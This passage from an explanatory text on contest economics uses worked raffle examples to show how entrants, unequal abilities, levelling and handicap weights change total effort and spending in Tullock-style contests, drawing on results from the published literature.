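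When no two contestants have exactly the same costs, the active fraction can similarly fall as the population grows. If 100 potential contestants have unit costs spread evenly from $1.01 to $2, the 15 with the lowest costs compete under Stein's procedure. With 10,000 potential contestants spread evenly over almost the same range, 142 compete, so the active fraction falls from 15% to 1.4%. Arnosti and Weinberg report that Mark Gradstein reached a similar result in 1995 for costs drawn at random, with the fraction who enter falling to zero as the number of potential entrants grows.

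The ablest type cannot shut out the others if it has only one member. Cornes and Hartley consider one able contestant facing a growing crowd of equal but weaker ones. Everyone in the crowd stays active, because if they all gave up, the able contestant would cut its effort to almost nothing, and competing would be worthwhile for them again. If the able contestant's unit cost is a tenth of the others', its chance of winning approaches 90% as the crowd grows. Total spending approaches only 19% of the prize, so having many active contestants doesn't guarantee that they spend most of its value.

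These results depend on the first bit of spending buying input at a finite rate. When r is below 1, that rate is infinite, so no share function ever reaches zero. Suppose a newcomer gets half as much input as each of ten incumbents for the same spending. In the raffle, its costs would be twice theirs and it would stay out. With r = ½, it spends $1.28 on a $100 prize and has a 2.6% chance of winning, while each incumbent has a 9.7% chance.

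Everyone spends something in such a contest, but when there are many contestants and they differ in r, those with the lowest r have almost all the chances of winning, provided they remain a fixed fraction of the total. This is because they get the most out of very small outlays. Even a small entry fee can then keep the others out. Cornes and Hartley prove that when the fee is small enough, only the type with the lowest r enters, whatever the order in which potential contestants decide. An unlimited marginal return at zero effort is implausible for most real contests, so dropping out is probably the better prediction even where returns diminish.

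### When returns increase

If r is above 1, small efforts are not worth making, and a contestant that competes must have a share of at least (r − 1)/r, which is one third at r = 1.5. As total input rises, the contestant's share falls to this minimum and then jumps to zero. The sum of the shares also jumps, so it may never equal 1, or it may equal 1 in several ways.

Ability alone no longer decides who competes. Suppose that r = 1.5 and that three equal contestants each spend $33.33 on a $100 prize. A fourth contestant, who gets 40% more input than they do from the same spending, would lose money by spending any positive amount and so stays out. But if there were three contestants as able as the fourth, they could be the ones competing while the weaker three stayed out. Cornes and Hartley point out that equilibria of this kind exist, and the model gives the contestants no way to know which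 one to expect. An early start or a reputation for fighting hard might determine which one occurs. But weak incumbents can't keep out an outsider who is able enough. In this example, an outsider who got more than 50% more input than they do from the same spending would enter.

Sometimes there is no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which contestants choose fixed amounts rather than randomising. Suppose that Alan and Bob compete with r = 1.5, and that Alan gets three times as much input as Bob from the same spending. For both to be active in a pure equilibrium, each would have to spend $28.13. Bob would have a 25% chance of winning, worth $25, so he would lose $3.13 on average and would rather quit. But if Bob quits, Alan can win with a single cent, and then Bob wants to come back. At r = 1.5, Cornes and Hartley's condition rules out a pure equilibrium whenever the stronger of two contestants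 gets more than twice as much input from the same spending. In the raffle, two contestants always have a pure equilibrium, however unequal they are.

*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard it is for a computer to find a pure equilibrium when contestants differ in both ability and r. This is easy when every r is at most 1. The computer guesses a total, adds up the shares, and raises the guess if the sum is above one or lowers it if the sum is below one. Each guess can halve the remaining range, so ten more guesses make the answer about a thousand times more precise.

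Contestants with r between 1 and 2 cause the difficulty, because each has a range of totals at which it might be either active or inactive. It can be active if the total includes its own large input, but if the others produce nearly the same total without it, it does better to stay out. The computer therefore has to find a group of contestants whose shares add up to exactly one. Deciding whether such a group exists is NP-complete, as He and colleagues prove. This means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large case. With 30 such contestants, there are about a billion possible groups. Contestants with r above 2 add little to the search, because each would need a share above one half, so at most one can be active.

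If an equilibrium exists, an approximate one is easier to find. He and colleagues give a method that finds choices from which no contestant could gain more than a small amount by switching. Its running time grows manageably with the number of contestants and the precision required, as long as no r above 1 is too close to 1.

The hardness result is about the worst cases of large contests, and with ten contestants there are only 1,024 possible groups of competitors to check. Still, it gives a reason to doubt equilibrium predictions for large contests with increasing returns. If an analyst who knows everyone's abilities cannot work out who should compete, the contestants, who know less, may not reach an equilibrium either.

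## Calculating what an entrant of given strength does to total effort

Suppose Alan and Bob compete for a $100 prize by buying tickets at $1 each, and Carol then joins them. If she pays $1.50 a ticket, both the number of tickets sold and total spending rise. If she pays 25 cents, the number of tickets rises from 50 to about 89, but total spending falls from $50 to about $37. Whether an entrant increases total effort therefore depends on how strong the entrant is and on whether effort is measured in tickets or dollars.

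These results apply when each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort (r = 1), all contestants choose their effort at the same time, and each contestant's cost per unit of effort is constant.

### Effective effort always rises

Let m be the number of active contestants, whom Stein's procedure identifies, and let C be the sum of their unit costs. Setting the sum of their shares, m − CY/V, equal to one gives effective effort:

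Y = (m − 1)V / C

With Carol paying 25 cents, that is 2 × 100 / 2.25, or 88.9 tickets.

In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1996) derive the same formula for a research tournament. In their model, a firm's research effort is like a number of tries at an innovation, and the firm with the best innovation wins a prize. Every try is equally likely to turn out best, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of the tries, as in the raffle. Here Y is the total amount of research.

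An entrant that competes always raises Y. Before it arrives, the incumbents' shares add up to one. At the same Y, the entrant would want a positive share, so the shares would add up to more than one. Each share falls as Y rises, so Y has to rise until they add up to one again. This argument holds even if the entrant drives some incumbents out. Cornes and Hartley extend it to contestants with diminishing returns and show that every active incumbent's expected payoff falls.

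One entrant can raise total effort only so far, however able it is. At least two contestants are always active, so effective effort always stays below the second-ablest contestant's dropout point, which is the prize divided by that contestant's unit cost. Here the unit cost is $1 and the dropout point is 100 tickets. If Carol paid one cent a ticket, the total would be 99.5 tickets, and no price above zero would bring it to 100. If the total did reach 100, Alan and Bob would stop buying, leaving Carol without rivals.

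A single entrant can at most double effective effort against two equal incumbents, and raise it by at most 11% against ten. A second able entrant can raise it much more. If Dave also joins and, like Carol, pays 25 cents per ticket, Alan and Bob drop out, and Carol and Dave buy 200 tickets between them.

### Entrants who want the prize more

Total spending is just as easy to predict when contestants differ only in how much they value the prize. If every ticket costs everyone $1, the number of dollars spent equals the number of tickets sold, so an entrant that raises one also raises the other. Thach and colleagues give a formula for each contestant's spending in this case. Adding up over the m active contestants, whose valuations are v₁ to vₘ, gives

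X = (m − 1) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₘ)

*Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (Matros, 2006) proves that adding a player to such a contest increases rent dissipation and reduces each player's chance of winning. Each player's spending may rise or fall.

Suppose that Alan values the prize at $300 and Bob values it at $100. Alan spends $56.25 and Bob spends $18.75. If Carol, who also values the prize at $100, joins them, she spends $12.24 and Bob cuts his spending to the same amount, but Alan raises his to $61.22. As before, a contestant's best reply is largest when its rivals spend a quarter of its value for the prize, which is $75 for Alan and $25 for Bob. Alan's rivals were spending far less than $75, so he responds to the added competition by spending more. Bob already faced more than $25, and Alan's extra spending discourages him further.

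An entrant's effect on total spending depends heavily on whether it is strong because it values the prize highly or because it is good at competing. Díaz-García and colleagues' formula for the number of tickets each contestant buys, like the earlier participation rule, uses only the ratio of unit cost to valuation. Suppose again that Alan and Bob each value the prize at $100 and pay $1 a ticket. A Carol who values the prize at $400 and pays $1 a ticket has the same ratio as a Carol who values it at $100 and pays 25 cents. Either Carol buys 69 tickets and wins 78% of the time, and Alan and Bob buy the same number of tickets against both. But total spending is $88.89 with the first Carol, who spends $69.14, and $37.04 with the second, who spends $17.28.

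When the keen Carol enters, total spending rises but uses up a smaller share of what is at stake. She values the prize at $400 and usually wins, so its average value to the winner rises from $100 to about $333. Spending falls from 50% of that value to 27%.

### Entrants who are more able

From here on, everyone values the prize equally and only unit costs differ. To find total spending, start with one contestant. It holds sY tickets, which cost c each. The share function, s = 1 − cY/V, can be rearranged as cY = V(1 − s), so the contestant spends

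x = Vs(1 − s)

Its spending depends only on the prize and its chance of winning. Contestants who are almost sure to win spend little, as do those who are almost sure to lose, and spending is highest at a 50% chance. Since the shares add up to one, the dissipation ratio is

D = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²)

D is the chance that two tickets drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different contestants. It is low when one contestant holds most of the tickets.

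We can also write D in terms of unit costs. Each active contestant's share is 1 − (m − 1)c/C. Squaring these shares and adding them up gives

2 − m + (m − 1)² × (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₘ²) / C²

The last fraction equals (1 + CV²)/m, where CV is the coefficient of variation of the active contestants' unit costs. This is their standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) divided by their mean. Subtracting the whole expression from one leaves

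D = ((m − 1)/m) × (1 − (m − 1)CV²)

With unit costs of $1, $1 and 25 cents, the mean is 75 cents and CV² is 0.222. D is therefore 0.667 × 0.556, or 0.37.

The first factor is the dissipation ratio for m identical contestants. Cornes and Hartley prove that unequal contestants always spend less than this, and the second factor shows how much less. An entrant increases m, which raises the first factor, but it can lower the second factor by more. Franke and colleagues' general formula for the total effort of unequal contestants yields the same value of D. The version with CV is a rearrangement. The entrant tables, break-even costs and examples below are calculated from these formulas rather than taken from the papers.

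Effective effort Y and the dissipation ratio D both depend on the number of active contestants. Y also depends on their average unit cost but not on the spread of their costs, while D depends on the spread but not on the average. This separation probably doesn't carry over to contests in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Ryvkin (2013), in *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, finds that with such costs, more variation in ability raises total effort if costs do not climb too steeply and lowers it if they do.

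### Two equal incumbents

If Alan and Bob pay $1 a ticket and an entrant pays c, the formula for D becomes 2c(4 − c)/(2 + c)² as long as c is at most 2. For a $100 prize, this gives:

| Entrant's price per ticket | Entrant's chance of winning | Entrant spends | Each incumbent spends | Total spending | Tickets sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 0% | $0.00 | $25.00 | $50.00 | 50.0 |
| $1.50 | 14% | $12.24 | $24.49 | $61.22 | 57.1 |
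| $1.00 | 33% | $22.22 | $22.22 | $66.67 | 66.7 |
| $0.50 | 60% | $24.00 | $16.00 | $56.00 | 80.0 |
| $0.40 | 67% | $22.22 | $13.89 | $50.00 | 83.3 |
| $0.25 | 78% | $17.28 | $9.88 | $37.04 | 88.9 |

An entrant whose price is just below $2 adds almost nothing to total spending. An evenly matched entrant adds the most, raising D from 0.50 to 0.67. An entrant whose price is 40 cents is 2.5 times as able as the incumbents and leaves D at 0.50, and an even abler one lowers it.

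A weak entrant raises total spending because the incumbents barely cut theirs. A player spends the most when their chance of winning is 50%, and spends only slightly less when it is close to 50%. Alan and Bob each start at 50%, so losing a small part of that chance to the entrant hardly changes what they spend. When the entrant pays $1.50 a ticket and spends $12.24, Alan and Bob together cut their spending by only $1.02.

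A strong entrant wins so often that the incumbents cut their spending heavily. At 25 cents a ticket, it wins 78% of the time, and Alan and Bob, left with an 11% chance each, reduce their combined spending by $30.25. The entrant spends only $17.28, so total spending falls. The entrant's spending peaks at a price of about 67 cents, where it wins half the time. As the price drops below that, it buys more tickets but spends less overall.

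Total spending equals the number of tickets sold times the average price. When the entrant pays 25 cents a ticket, its entry raises the number of tickets sold by 78% but lowers the average price by 58%, from $1 to 42 cents.

Most of the money that the contestants no longer spend goes to the entrant. Its expected payoff is $60.49, while Alan's and Bob's each fall from $25 to $1.23.

A charity that runs the raffle to raise money would want to exclude the entrant who pays 25 cents a ticket, since the table shows that this would raise spending from $37.04 to $50. In a 1993 paper on all-pay contests, where the biggest spender always wins, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries found that an organiser can sometimes collect more by excluding the contestants who value the prize most. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that this exclusion principle does not apply to a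 raffle. But Fang's lobbyists differ in how much they value the prize, and excluding the keenest of them removes more spending than it brings back from the others. A contestant with cheap tickets contributes much less money for the same number of tickets, so a raffle can raise more without it.

### Larger and less equal fields

Which entrant would raise total spending the most? Suppose that there are n incumbents, that S is the sum of their unit costs and Q is the sum of their squared unit costs. If everyone stays active after an entrant with unit cost c joins, the dissipation ratio is

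D = n − n²(Q + c²) / (S + c)²

This is highest when (Q + c²)/(S + c)² is lowest. Setting the derivative to zero gives c(S + c) = Q + c², which simplifies to

c = Q / S

The entrant that raises spending most therefore has a unit cost equal to the incumbents' sum of squared costs divided by their sum of costs. If the incumbents are equal, this is their shared unit cost. If they differ, it is an average weighted toward the weaker ones, so the entrant is slightly weaker than the average incumbent. For the three incumbents in the earlier example, with unit costs of $2, $3 and $3.50, it is $2.97, compared with a mean of $2.83. An entrant with this cost raises total spending from $60.21 to $66.92.

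The formula fails if an entrant with a unit cost of Q/S would push out an incumbent. Suppose the incumbents' unit costs are 50 cents, 50 cents and 99 cents. Q/S is then about 74 cents, and the weakest incumbent would drop out if an entrant with that cost joined. Recalculating without that incumbent shows that the entrant that raises spending most has a unit cost of 50 cents.

As the number of equal incumbents grows, entrants have less room to raise spending. With unit costs of $1 for the incumbents, the entrant leaves total spending unchanged at a cost of n(n − 1)/(n² + 1):

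| Incumbents | Entrant competes if its cost is below | Entrant lowers total spending if its cost is below | Largest possible rise in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.00 | $0.40 | $16.67 |
| 3 | $1.50 | $0.60 | $8.33 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $0.71 | $5.00 |
| 10 | $1.11 | $0.89 | $0.91 |

To reduce total spending, an entrant must be more than 2.5 times as able as each incumbent if there are two of them, but only more than about 12% more able if there are ten. An entrant twice as able as each of ten incumbents reduces total spending from $90 to $70.29, even though effective effort rises slightly, from 90 tickets to 95. The entrant spends $24.94, but the incumbents cut their spending from $9 each to about $4.54.

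Barely viable entrants also add less to total spending when there are more incumbents. With more than two equal incumbents, each has less than a 50% chance of winning, so it is no longer at the point where its spending peaks and cuts back noticeably when it loses share. With n incumbents, a very weak entrant raises total spending by about 2/n of what it spends. That is nearly every dollar with two incumbents, 50 cents in the dollar with four, and 20 cents with ten.

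### One leader and a crowd of followers

Incumbents are often unequal. In the earlier example, Alan pays 33 cents a ticket, Bob pays $1, and each spends $18.75. If Carol joins at $1 a ticket, Alan's chance of winning falls from 75% to 71%, and he raises his spending to $20.41 because the contest is now a little closer. Bob cuts his to $12.24, and Carol spends the same amount. Total spending rises from $37.50 to $44.90.

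If more people like Bob and Carol keep joining, the contest becomes the one described earlier, with one able leader and a growing crowd of weaker followers. Cornes and Hartley give a general formula for the dissipation ratio that it approaches. Let k be a follower's ability divided by the leader's, or equivalently the leader's unit cost divided by a follower's. With f followers whose unit cost is 1, effective effort is

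Y = fV / (f + k)

(The expression for Y printed in their example leaves out an inverse, but their dissipation ratio is correct.)

As f grows, Y approaches V, the point at which followers would drop out. The leader's share approaches 1 − k, so its spending approaches Vk(1 − k). The followers together hold the remaining share, k. Each of them has a tiny chance of winning and makes almost no profit, so together they spend about Vk. Adding the two amounts gives

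D → k(2 − k)

Even a few followers bring the dissipation ratio fairly close to this limit:

| Followers | Followers half as able as the leader (k = 0.5) | Followers a tenth as able (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.19 |

When the leader is ten times as able as everyone else, the number of followers makes almost no difference to total spending and little difference to effective effort, which is about 91 tickets with one follower and never reaches 100 with more.

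A second leader has a much larger effect, and its direction depends on how weak the followers are. Suppose there are 100 followers and the newcomer is as able as the leader. If the followers are a tenth as able, they all drop out, and the first leader, who had been winning easily while spending little, now has to work hard. The two leaders raise effective effort from about 100 tickets to 500 and total spending from $19 to $50.

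If the followers are half as able as the leaders, a second leader again drives them all out, but total spending falls from $74.50 to $50. Effective effort hardly changes, rising from 99.5 tickets to 100. Spending falls because the leaders now produce all the tickets, including those the followers had been producing at twice the cost. When there are very many followers, a second leader lowers total spending if the followers are more than about 29% as able as the leaders. Whether an entrant who matches the strongest incumbent raises spending therefore depends on how able the other contestants are.

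### When the organiser can change the prize

So far the prize has stayed the same when someone enters. An organiser that wants a given amount of research could instead offer a smaller prize when there are more contestants. Fullerton and McAfee ask how many firms such an organiser should admit if it can also charge them to enter.

In their model, every admitted firm pays the same entry fee. The organiser can charge at most the weakest admitted firm's expected profit after any fixed cost of taking part. The organiser's net cost is the prize minus the total fees.

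Suppose the organiser wants 50 units of research and two firms can each produce it at $1 a unit. The organiser must offer a $100 prize. Each firm then expects a profit of $25 before fixed costs, so the organiser can recover $50 in entry fees, less the firms' fixed costs. Its net cost is therefore $50 plus the fixed costs of two firms. If it admits a third firm with the same unit cost, a $75 prize is enough. Each firm's expected profit before fixed costs falls to $8.33 and the fees fall to $25, less fixed costs, so the net cost is $50 plus the fixed costs of three firms.

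A weaker third firm is a much worse deal for the organiser. If that firm pays $1.50 per unit of research, the prize has to be $87.50 to get the same 50 units. The firm then expects a profit of only $1.79, which limits the entry fee. Since all three firms pay the same fee, the organiser can recover at most $5.36, so the research costs it $82.14 plus fixed costs.

Fullerton and McAfee prove that an organiser pays least for a given amount of effort by admitting just two firms, provided that the weakest firm's cost does not fall relative to the average as the organiser admits more firms. An entrant that raises effective effort for a fixed prize can therefore still make a given amount of effort more expensive to buy. This result depends on the organiser being able to charge for entry. Without fees, the organiser would pay the full prize, and admitting the third firm would save it $12.50 even if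 that firm's effort cost $1.50 a unit.

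## Calculating what happens when weaker contestants catch up

A weak contestant can become a stronger one without anybody joining or leaving the contest. Suppose that Alan pays $1 a ticket in the $100 raffle and Bob pays $4, and that Bob finds ways to bring his price down. The two-player formula for the dissipation ratio keeps its form if each unit cost is replaced by the contestant's ability, a, which is the number of tickets it gets for a dollar:

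D = 2a₁a₂ / (a₁ + a₂)²

Alan's price stays at $1 while Bob's falls:

| Bob's price per ticket | Bob's chance of winning | Each spends | Total spending | Tickets sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 20% | $16.00 | $32.00 | 20.0 |
| $2.00 | 33% | $22.22 | $44.44 | 33.3 |
| $1.00 | 50% | $25.00 | $50.00 | 50.0 |
| $0.50 | 67% | $22.22 | $44.44 | 66.7 |

Total spending is highest when Alan and Bob pay the same price per ticket, and it falls again if Bob overtakes Alan. Most of the rise comes while Bob is still far behind. Total spending rises by $12.44 when his price falls from $4 to $2, but by only $5.56 when it falls from $2 to $1. The number of tickets sold rises with each row of the table.

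### The discouragement effect

When inequality between contestants reduces effort, economists call it the discouragement effect. The usual explanation is that the weaker contestant gives up because effort does little to improve its chances, and the stronger one then relaxes. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* gives a slightly different reason for the stronger contestant to relax: it can get the same chance of winning with less effort.

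The raffle fits this story well. If Alan kept buying 25 tickets after Bob's price rose from $1 to $4, Bob would buy none. Alan can therefore cut back, and he settles at 16 tickets, while Bob's best response is to buy 4.

The effect is also a popular argument for levelling, which means bringing contestants' abilities closer together. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, give the examples of handicaps for strong golfers and extra weights for favourite horses. If inequality always lowered effort, levelling would make a contest fairer and also increase effort.

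Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the theory does not support such a general claim. They begin with models of relative types, in which total effort stays the same if two equal contestants improve by the same amount. Spending in the raffle works this way, since equal contestants spend $25 each whatever the ticket price. Drugov and Ryvkin then give another such model in which inequality raises total effort.

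In that model, each contestant's output is its effort plus some luck, and the higher output wins. Being stronger makes a contestant's own effort count for more and its rival's count for less. If τ is Alan's ability divided by Bob's, and e₁ and e₂ are their efforts, Alan wins with probability

p₁ = ½ + τe₁ − e₂/τ

The prize is worth 1 and an effort of e costs e²/2. One more unit of effort adds τ to Alan's chance of winning and costs him e₁, so he chooses e₁ = τ. Bob likewise chooses 1/τ. Their total effort, τ + 1/τ, is lowest when they are equally able (τ = 1). If Alan is 25% more able (τ = 1.25), he works 25% harder than if they were equally able and Bob works 20% less hard, so total effort is 2.5% higher.

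Alan keeps up his effort here because an extra unit adds as much to his chance of winning when he is ahead as when he is level. In a raffle, it adds less the further ahead he gets. The example has a small weakness, which is that Bob's effort would cost him more than he wins on average, so he would quit if he could. Making effort four times as costly fixes this and leaves the percentages unchanged.

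Drugov and Ryvkin also object to the usual explanation in models where inequality does lower total effort. In another of their examples, total effort is proportional to √(1 + τ) + √(1 − τ), where τ is now the difference between the two abilities. At τ = 0.5, the stronger contestant works 22% harder than it would against an equal, and the weaker one works 29% less hard. Total effort falls by about 3%, even though the stronger contestant has not relaxed. They show that in models of relative types, when two equal contestants become slightly unequal, one normally raises its effort by about as much as the other cuts it. The raffle is unusual because both contestants cut their effort. Drugov and Ryvkin know of only one other widely used model where this happens, and that model is a different form of the raffle.

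Inequality can also raise effort by changing how often close finishes happen. In *Simple Equilibria in General Contests*, Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2019) study two players whose output depends on effort and on a skill that neither knows exactly. A little more effort changes the winner only if the two would otherwise have tied, so incentives depend on how likely ties are and how effectively extra effort breaks them.

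Suppose that output is skill times effort, that two players' skills are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the cost of effort rises with its fourth power. If one player's skill is instead drawn only from the top half of that range, close finishes happen only when both players are highly skilled, which is when effort achieves more. Both players then work about 11% harder, although they have become less equal.

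*Player strength and effort in contests* adds that weaker players might try to make up for low ability by working harder, and that the usual prediction, that stronger players work harder, comes from how theorists have modelled strength. The results for the raffle still hold, but anyone who invokes the discouragement effect in another contest needs a reason to think that the contest resembles a raffle.

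### Which average stays the same

In models of absolute types, total effort changes when equal contestants improve together. The raffle is also such a model if effort is measured in tickets instead of dollars, because contestants buy more tickets when the price falls for everyone. Two of the examples in Drugov and Ryvkin's tables are the same raffle, with effort measured in dollars in one and in tickets in the other.

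For absolute types, it is not enough to ask what happens when contestants become more equal, because they can become equal at a high level or at a low one. Suppose that Alan pays 50 cents a ticket and Bob pays $1.50. They buy 50 tickets between them and spend $37.50. Here are three ways of making them equal:

| New price for both | What stays the same | Total spending | Tickets sold |
|---|---|---|---|
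| $0.75 | Average number of tickets per dollar | $50.00 | 66.7 |
| $1.00 | Average price | $50.00 | 50.0 |
| $1.20 | Neither | $50.00 | 41.7 |

All three bring Alan's and Bob's prices together and raise total spending by a third, but the number of tickets can rise, stay the same or fall. As before, effective effort, Y, depends on the average price but not on the spread. Y is therefore proportional to the harmonic mean of the two abilities, which is 1 divided by the average unit cost.

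In other contests, total spending depends on a different average. Drugov and Ryvkin give a model that one can read as a raffle between two players. The owner of the drawn ticket wins the prize only some of the time, and the other player wins it otherwise. If Alan's drawn tickets win 90% of the time and Bob's win 60%, the two spend $25 in total on a $100 prize. They also spend $25 if both rates are 75%, so total spending here depends on the ordinary average of the rates.

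Drugov and Ryvkin prove that in a two-player model of absolute types, some average of the two players' types always determines total effort. If that average belongs to the family that includes the ordinary, geometric and harmonic means, a modeller can produce either a discouragement effect or its opposite by choosing which average to hold fixed. The claim that inequality reduces effort is therefore incomplete without a description of what happened to each contestant.

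### Falling behind during a contest

Even equal contestants can become unequal if a contest has several rounds. Suppose Alan and Bob play a best-of-three series of raffles for a single $100 prize, with tickets at $1. If they are tied going into the third round, they spend a total of $50 on it, and each expects a profit of $25 from that round.

Suppose Alan won the first round. Winning the second would give him $100, and losing it would take him to a third round worth $25 to him, so he has $75 at stake. Bob can gain only the $25 that a third round is worth to him. Together they spend $18.75 in the second round, and Alan spends three quarters of it. If Bob wins and catches up, their total spending rises to $50 in the third round.

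Drugov and Ryvkin point out that a round like this resembles a single contest between players who value the prize differently, because the leader gains more from another win than the follower does. They expect the size and even the direction of the effect to depend on the details. In the raffle version, though, catching up during the contest has a large effect on effort even though nobody's ability has changed.

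### Steep costs and large contests

To illustrate Ryvkin's result about rising effort costs, we can compare two groups of ten contestants, both with an average ability of 1. In one group, all ten have an ability of 1, and in the other, five have an ability of 1.2 and five have 0.8. Each contestant's cost of effort is the effort raised to some power, divided by the contestant's ability.

If the power is 1, so that every unit of effort costs the same, the five weaker contestants drop out, and total effort is 6.7% higher than among equals. At a power of 1.5 it is 0.4% higher, and at 2 it is 0.2% lower. The more steeply costs rise, the harder it is for the stronger contestants to make up for the weaker half's lost effort. Making these ten contestants equal would therefore raise total effort only if costs rise steeply enough.

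Ryvkin's method assumes that contestants differ only slightly. He finds the same pattern whether or not they know each other's abilities.

So far the average has stayed the same while abilities spread out or came together. One might expect that simply making contestants more able would always raise effort, but Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, give a counterexample with two players in which the biggest spender always wins. If the prize is worth v to the weaker player and w to the stronger one, average total spending is

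v/2 + v²/(2w)

If Alan values the prize at $60 and Bob values it at $50, together they spend $45.83 on average. If Alan's valuation rises to $90, their average total falls to $38.89. If Bob's valuation also rises, to $55, the average total is $44.31, still below the original $45.83 even though both now value the prize more.

In the raffle, greater ability can lower total spending, as Alan's cheap tickets did, but not the number of tickets sold.

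Olszewski and Siegel show that the exception disappears from their model when there are very many contestants and many prizes, as in college admissions. Raising abilities across the population then always raises total effort. A student competes mainly with others of similar ability for a slightly better place, so a brilliant applicant does not discourage an average one. When abilities rise, some students may face less competition from their nearest rivals, but others higher up then face more, and the increase outweighs the reduction. Weak contestants in a race for one prize cannot avoid the leader in this way, so the result gives little reason to expect the same there.

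### What an organiser who wants effort would do

An organiser may be able to favour weak contestants without improving their ability, by counting each of their tickets more than once. Franke and colleagues calculate which weights produce the most effort, measured as the unweighted number of tickets bought.

With two contestants, the organiser should remove the whole advantage. If Alan pays 33 cents a ticket and Bob pays $1, each of Bob's tickets should count as three of Alan's. Each then has an even chance of winning and spends $25, so Alan buys 75 tickets and Bob buys 25. That makes 100 tickets in total, compared with 75 without the weights.

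With more contestants, the organiser should remove only part of the advantage. Let k be the number of active contestants, cᵢ the unit cost of one of them and C the sum of their unit costs. Under the best weights, the cost of a weighted ticket to that contestant is proportional to

1 + (k − 2)cᵢ/C

With two contestants the last term is zero, so their costs become equal. With three or more, a contestant with a higher unit cost keeps some of its disadvantage. Removing it entirely would too greatly reduce the effort of the strong contestants, who produce tickets at a lower cost.

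One of Franke and colleagues' examples has seven contestants with unit costs from 1 to 7. With a $100 prize and no weights, only the two with the lowest costs compete, and they buy 33.3 tickets. The best weights bring in the contestants with costs of 3 and 4 and raise the total to 42.1. The fourth contestant's tickets count 2.7 times as much as the first's, so its effective cost is 1.5 times the first's instead of 4 times. The other three stay out. Total spending rises 58%, from $44.44 to $70, and the organiser gets 26% more effort.

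In every case that Franke and colleagues computed, the organiser should keep the k-th contestant active if (k − 2)cₖ is less than the sum of the first k unit costs. The ordinary test for competing uses k − 1 instead of k − 2, so the best weights bring in contestants who would otherwise stay out.

With three or more potential contestants, the best weights keep at least three active. Any third contestant, however weak, passes the test alongside the first two, and Franke and colleagues prove that adding it brings in more effort than the others withdraw. Fullerton and McAfee's organiser, who wanted only two firms, could charge for entry and choose the size of the prize, whereas here the prize is fixed and there are no fees.

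### Catching up compared with adding a rival

Weights change the odds but leave everyone's technology alone. When a follower really catches up, it also gets more from each dollar. To compare this with adding a rival, take a raffle for $100 in which a leader pays $1 a ticket and three followers pay $2 each:

| Change | Leader's chance of winning | Total spending | Tickets sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | $61.22 | 42.9 |
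| A fourth follower joins at $2 | 56% | $64.20 | 44.4 |
| One follower's price falls to $1.25 | 52% | $56.64 | 48.0 |
| All three followers' prices fall to $1.25 | 37% | $73.13 | 63.2 |

Adding a fourth follower raises D from 0.61 to 0.64 and hardly changes the number of tickets. If the original three catch up most of the way instead, D rises to 0.73 and the number of tickets rises by almost half. A far smaller improvement by those three would have the same effect as adding a fourth. Cutting their price by about 4% would result in the same number of tickets, and cutting it by about 9% would result in the same total spending.

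Adding more followers who pay $2 a ticket could not raise the number of tickets to 63, because they would stop buying once the total reached 50. It would take 27 such followers to match the spending of the three who catch up.

Almost all of this change comes from the three followers, who raise their combined spending from $36.73 to $49.86 as they catch up and get more tickets for each dollar. The leader's spending falls only slightly, from $24.49 to $23.27, because its chance of winning stays fairly close to 50% throughout.

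If only one follower catches up, total spending falls. This follower has a 40% chance of winning and spends $24, but the other two drop to 4% each and cut their spending from $12.24 to $3.84. The follower that catches up is closer to the leader but now well ahead of the other two. The number of tickets still rises, by more than three times as much as when a fourth follower joins.

When there are few contestants and their prices are already close, adding a contestant raises total effort more than closing the price gap does. If Alan pays $1 a ticket and Bob pays $1.10, they buy 47.6 tickets in total and spend $49.89. If Bob's price falls to $1, they buy 50 tickets and spend only 11 cents more. If Carol joins at $1.10 instead, the total rises to 62.5 tickets and spending rises to $66.41.

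### Weakening the leader instead

The followers' relative position would improve just as much if the leader's price rose from $1 to $1.60 while the three followers still paid $2 a ticket. The followers' prices would then be 25% above the leader's, as they were when the followers' prices fell to $1.25. Each contestant's chance of winning would be the same as in that case, and so would total spending, at $73.13. But the contestants would buy only 39.5 tickets, fewer than the 42.9 they bought before any prices changed.

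The dissipation ratio alone does not distinguish these two kinds of levelling, although one greatly raises effective effort and the other slightly lowers it. Levelling can also leave effective effort unchanged. If all four contestants paid $1.75 per ticket, the average of the original prices, they would still buy 42.9 tickets in total, but total spending would rise to $75.

Chowdhury and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2006 paper by Marco Runkel, in which raising the strongest player's cost of effort makes a contest closer but reduces total performance. An organiser might accept that if the audience enjoys a close finish, but one who wants research done would do better to help the weaker contestants.

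Weakening the leaders can also bring in contestants who had stayed out, which reduces the fall in effective effort. Suppose that Alan and Bob each pay $1 a ticket and three others, who would have to pay $2, stay out. If Alan's and Bob's prices both rise to $1.50 and nobody else can enter, the number of tickets falls from 50 to 33.3. If the three others can enter, they all do, and the number falls only to 44.4. Total spending then rises from $50 to $74.07, even though no contestant has become stronger.

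## Checking whether the answer survives a different winning rule

In the raffle, every new buyer who finds it worth competing raises the number of tickets sold. Other winning rules can reverse this result. A winning rule is an assumption about how effort and luck determine the winner, so the right rule depends on the contest.

Suppose one lobbyist spends $60 and another spends $40. If multiplying both amounts by ten would leave their odds unchanged, only the ratio of their efforts matters, as in Tullock's rule. If adding $1,000 to both amounts would leave the odds unchanged, only the gap matters. If the first lobbyist would be certain to win in every case, the highest effort wins outright.

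### When the highest effort wins outright

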